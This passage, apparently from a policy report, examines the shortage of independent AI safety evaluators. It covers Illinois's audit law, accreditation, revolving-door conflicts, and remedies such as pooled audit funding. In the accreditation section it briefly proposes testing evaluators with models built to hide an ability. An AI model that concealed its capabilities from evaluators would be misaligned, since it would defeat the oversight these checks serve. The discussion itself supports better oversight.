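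This is a sensible response to a shortage, since a requirement with no exceptions could force companies to hire unqualified evaluators or delay safe models. But the company judges whether the candidates are good enough. It could offer so little time or such strict secrecy terms that good evaluators refuse, and then report that it found nobody. The AI Office could guard against this by asking each unsuccessful or unwilling candidate what the company offered. A shortage also weakens the rule most in fields such as virology, where few people can judge the company's own tests.

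Illinois has no such exemption. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Under the bill's text, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes having employed or contracted specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, describes the signed Act in almost the same words.

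Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, shortens this to a requirement that the auditor have technical expertise, but the bill is easier to satisfy. An accounting firm could claim the necessary experience by hiring a frontier safety specialist as a contractor, even if its own staff had never examined a model. This may be deliberate, because few firms would otherwise qualify. The audit provisions don't name anyone to approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge their competence.

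The bill does make it easier to examine auditors after the audit. Their report must list the people who worked on it, describe the method and the information they reviewed, and disclose any personal conflicts of interest. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor therefore has to look at the authority of senior staff, but not at whether a given evaluator can interpret a virology score. The developer publishes the report with redactions and could try to remove the names of the people who worked on the audit.

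Neither the developer nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party", and payment can't depend on the findings. The bill's definitions don't explain what counts as a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether the term covers Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic, which includes helping companies adopt Claude. It is also less clear whether it covers the large amounts of free model access that METR gets from AI companies and uses, though METR takes no money from them.

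If eight developers each needed five frontier safety specialists for an audit in early 2028, they would need 40 people at once, more than METR's whole staff in August 2026. Demand has already started to rise, because six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Accrediting organisations

Accreditation applies to an organisation, unlike the certificates described earlier, which show that an individual has passed an examination. A national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines an audit firm or laboratory against an international standard. Its assessors check how the organisation chooses and supervises its staff, protects its independence and handles complaints, and they watch it carry out real work. They return regularly, and the body can withdraw the accreditation.

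Certifying individual evaluators and accrediting their firms address different problems. An evaluator who passed a difficult exam might work for a firm that gives her two days and lets the client edit her report, and accreditation should catch that. An accredited firm might assign its weakest employee to a biology team, and requiring a personal certificate would help there. When a certified evaluator resigns, she takes her certificate with her, while the firm keeps its accreditation but has to show that someone else can do her work.

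ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Anthropic adopted. The competence it requires of auditors is in auditing management systems. A firm could meet the standard and still be unable to judge if a two-day course prepares someone to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to monitor their performance by comparing it with that of other laboratories, often by testing identical samples whose contents the organisers know. An accreditation body could similarly give METR, Apollo Research and a commercial firm the same model with a hidden ability and see which of them find it. The two auditing experiments show that researchers can already build such models. Accreditation would be premature for the rarest specialisms,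 because the body would have to recruit its assessors from the organisations it was assessing.

### One labour market

Outside checkers and developers hire many of the same people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, and Tom Cunningham, who is on METR's technical staff, both used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came to it after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, left for Anthropic in 2025. Of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, Tomek Korbak had come from the UK institute and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research.

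Checkers also recruit from one another. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the study of job postings for Epoch AI. Such hires strengthen METR but don't increase the number of outside experts. METR (2026) also recruits from leading doctoral programmes and among its own contractors, which does increase that number.

Former developer staff know where to look for problems. For example, someone who has run evaluations at a developer knows that a low score may come from a bad prompt, and knows which records would show whether it did. A rule barring former staff from outside checks would exclude many of the people best able to do them.

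The same history creates conflicts of interest. A researcher may still own shares in a former employer, have friends on the team she is assessing, or hope to work there. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and the Illinois report must disclose personal conflicts, but neither measure addresses the hope of a future job, which the pay gap makes more tempting.

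Research on other industries is mixed on whether the prospect of a later job makes checkers more lenient. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated had given those companies more generous ratings than other agencies did. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had mostly enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The pattern was different for lawyers based in Washington.

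AI evaluators are closer to the credit analysts, because the company they are assessing is also their likely future employer. A law firm hires a former regulator partly because they were a tough opponent. A developer might also value a tough evaluator, who would be good at finding its faults, but it might prefer someone easier to work with.

Outside checkers' dependence on companies for access adds to the problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Reuters reported that experts were also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but SecureBio, which has less access, needs the company's approval to publish at all. An evaluator in that position may find it hard to publish a damning result. Anthropic has said it will consider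 giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

METR has strict rules on donations and refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies. Yet its funders include individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It has also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Nothing suggests that these ties have affected METR's findings, which have often been unwelcome to Anthropic, but they show how hard it is to find money for this work that has no connection to the companies.

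The checkers also depend on each other. The UK institute is among METR's funders, and the EU AI Office pays METR to provide technical help in assessing loss of control. If METR has a blind spot, a developer's reviewer, a regulator and a public institute could all share it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for an evaluation industry modelled on larger, older ones. Those industries usually have more than a few firms that can give a second opinion.

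### The loss of university researchers

University scientists would be an alternative, since a professor with a permanent post doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. But industry has hired a growing share of them. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that almost 70% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, and that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. These figures cover AI in general and mostly North America, and there appears to be no similar data over time for safety specialists.

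Departing professors also stop teaching. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that graduates founded fewer AI start-ups after their universities lost AI professors to industry. They attribute this mainly to students learning less. Start-ups are a very indirect measure of skill, but if the effect on evaluators is similar, these departures would reduce the number of future evaluators as well as current ones.

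The trend is less of a problem in biology. Most virologists don't work for AI companies, and many at universities and public health laboratories could spot a correct answer that is marked wrong in the answer key. They would need a few weeks to learn how testers prompt models and how models answer questions. An outside team could probably find a virologist and a machine-learning engineer more easily than one person who is both.

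### Ways to get better checkers

A secondment would suit that virologist. Her university could lend her to an evaluator for two months a year, and she would keep a job that doesn't depend on any AI company. Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates takeovers, has long borrowed staff from law firms and banks. Secondments from developers are riskier. An OpenAI engineer on loan to the UK institute could teach colleagues how training runs fail. But because the engineer will soon be back at OpenAI, they shouldn't judge the company or see Anthropic's confidential files.

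Cooling-off periods are meant to keep checkers from being swayed by the hope of a job at the company they check. In the United States, an examiner who has had a senior role in supervising a particular bank generally can't work for that bank for a year after leaving. A similar rule for AI would bar METR's six embedded staff from joining Anthropic for a year but leave them free to work elsewhere. It could also put off recruits, which is a serious problem in a field this small. An evaluator could make the rule less off-putting by paying people during the wait. Even at METR's top salary, paying three former employees for the year would cost it about $1.5 million, roughly 2% of its recent commitments. A government institute would struggle to justify the expense.

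Governments can raise pay instead. Congress has exempted US bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scales so that they can compete with banks for staff. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in Mexico in which higher advertised salaries for public posts attracted abler applicants who were no less public-spirited. If the UK institute matched METR's top salary for 20 specialists, it would spend a little under £5 million more a year, or about 7% of its 2025–26 budget. That is affordable, though awkward to defend to the rest of the civil service. But if the institute only hires people away from METR, the total number of checkers stays the same.

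Pooled funding has the best evidence. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a neutral body would choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested such a system on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned auditors, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less.

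Illinois doesn't go this far. Its developers can't tie the fee to the result, but they still choose the auditor, who will want the contract again next year. Random assignment would remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, but it works only if several auditors are competent. If only one of three firms could interpret a virology test, drawing a firm at random would be worse than letting the developer pick the competent one. Repeat measurements were also simple in Gujarat, because a second inspector could put a probe in the same chimney. For AI, a second team would have to repeat part of an evaluation, which takes more of the same scarce experts.

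Training is the only one of these measures that clearly increases the number of experts. Programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, supply staff to evaluators and public institutes, but also to developers, who pay more. A funder could require some trainees to work for two years at an evaluator or a public body. It could also train people who are less likely to leave for a developer, such as professional auditors who need to learn how evaluations fail. Such courses would need to start in 2027 to help with the first Illinois audits, and the obvious teachers are METR and UK institute staff, who would have less time to review models.
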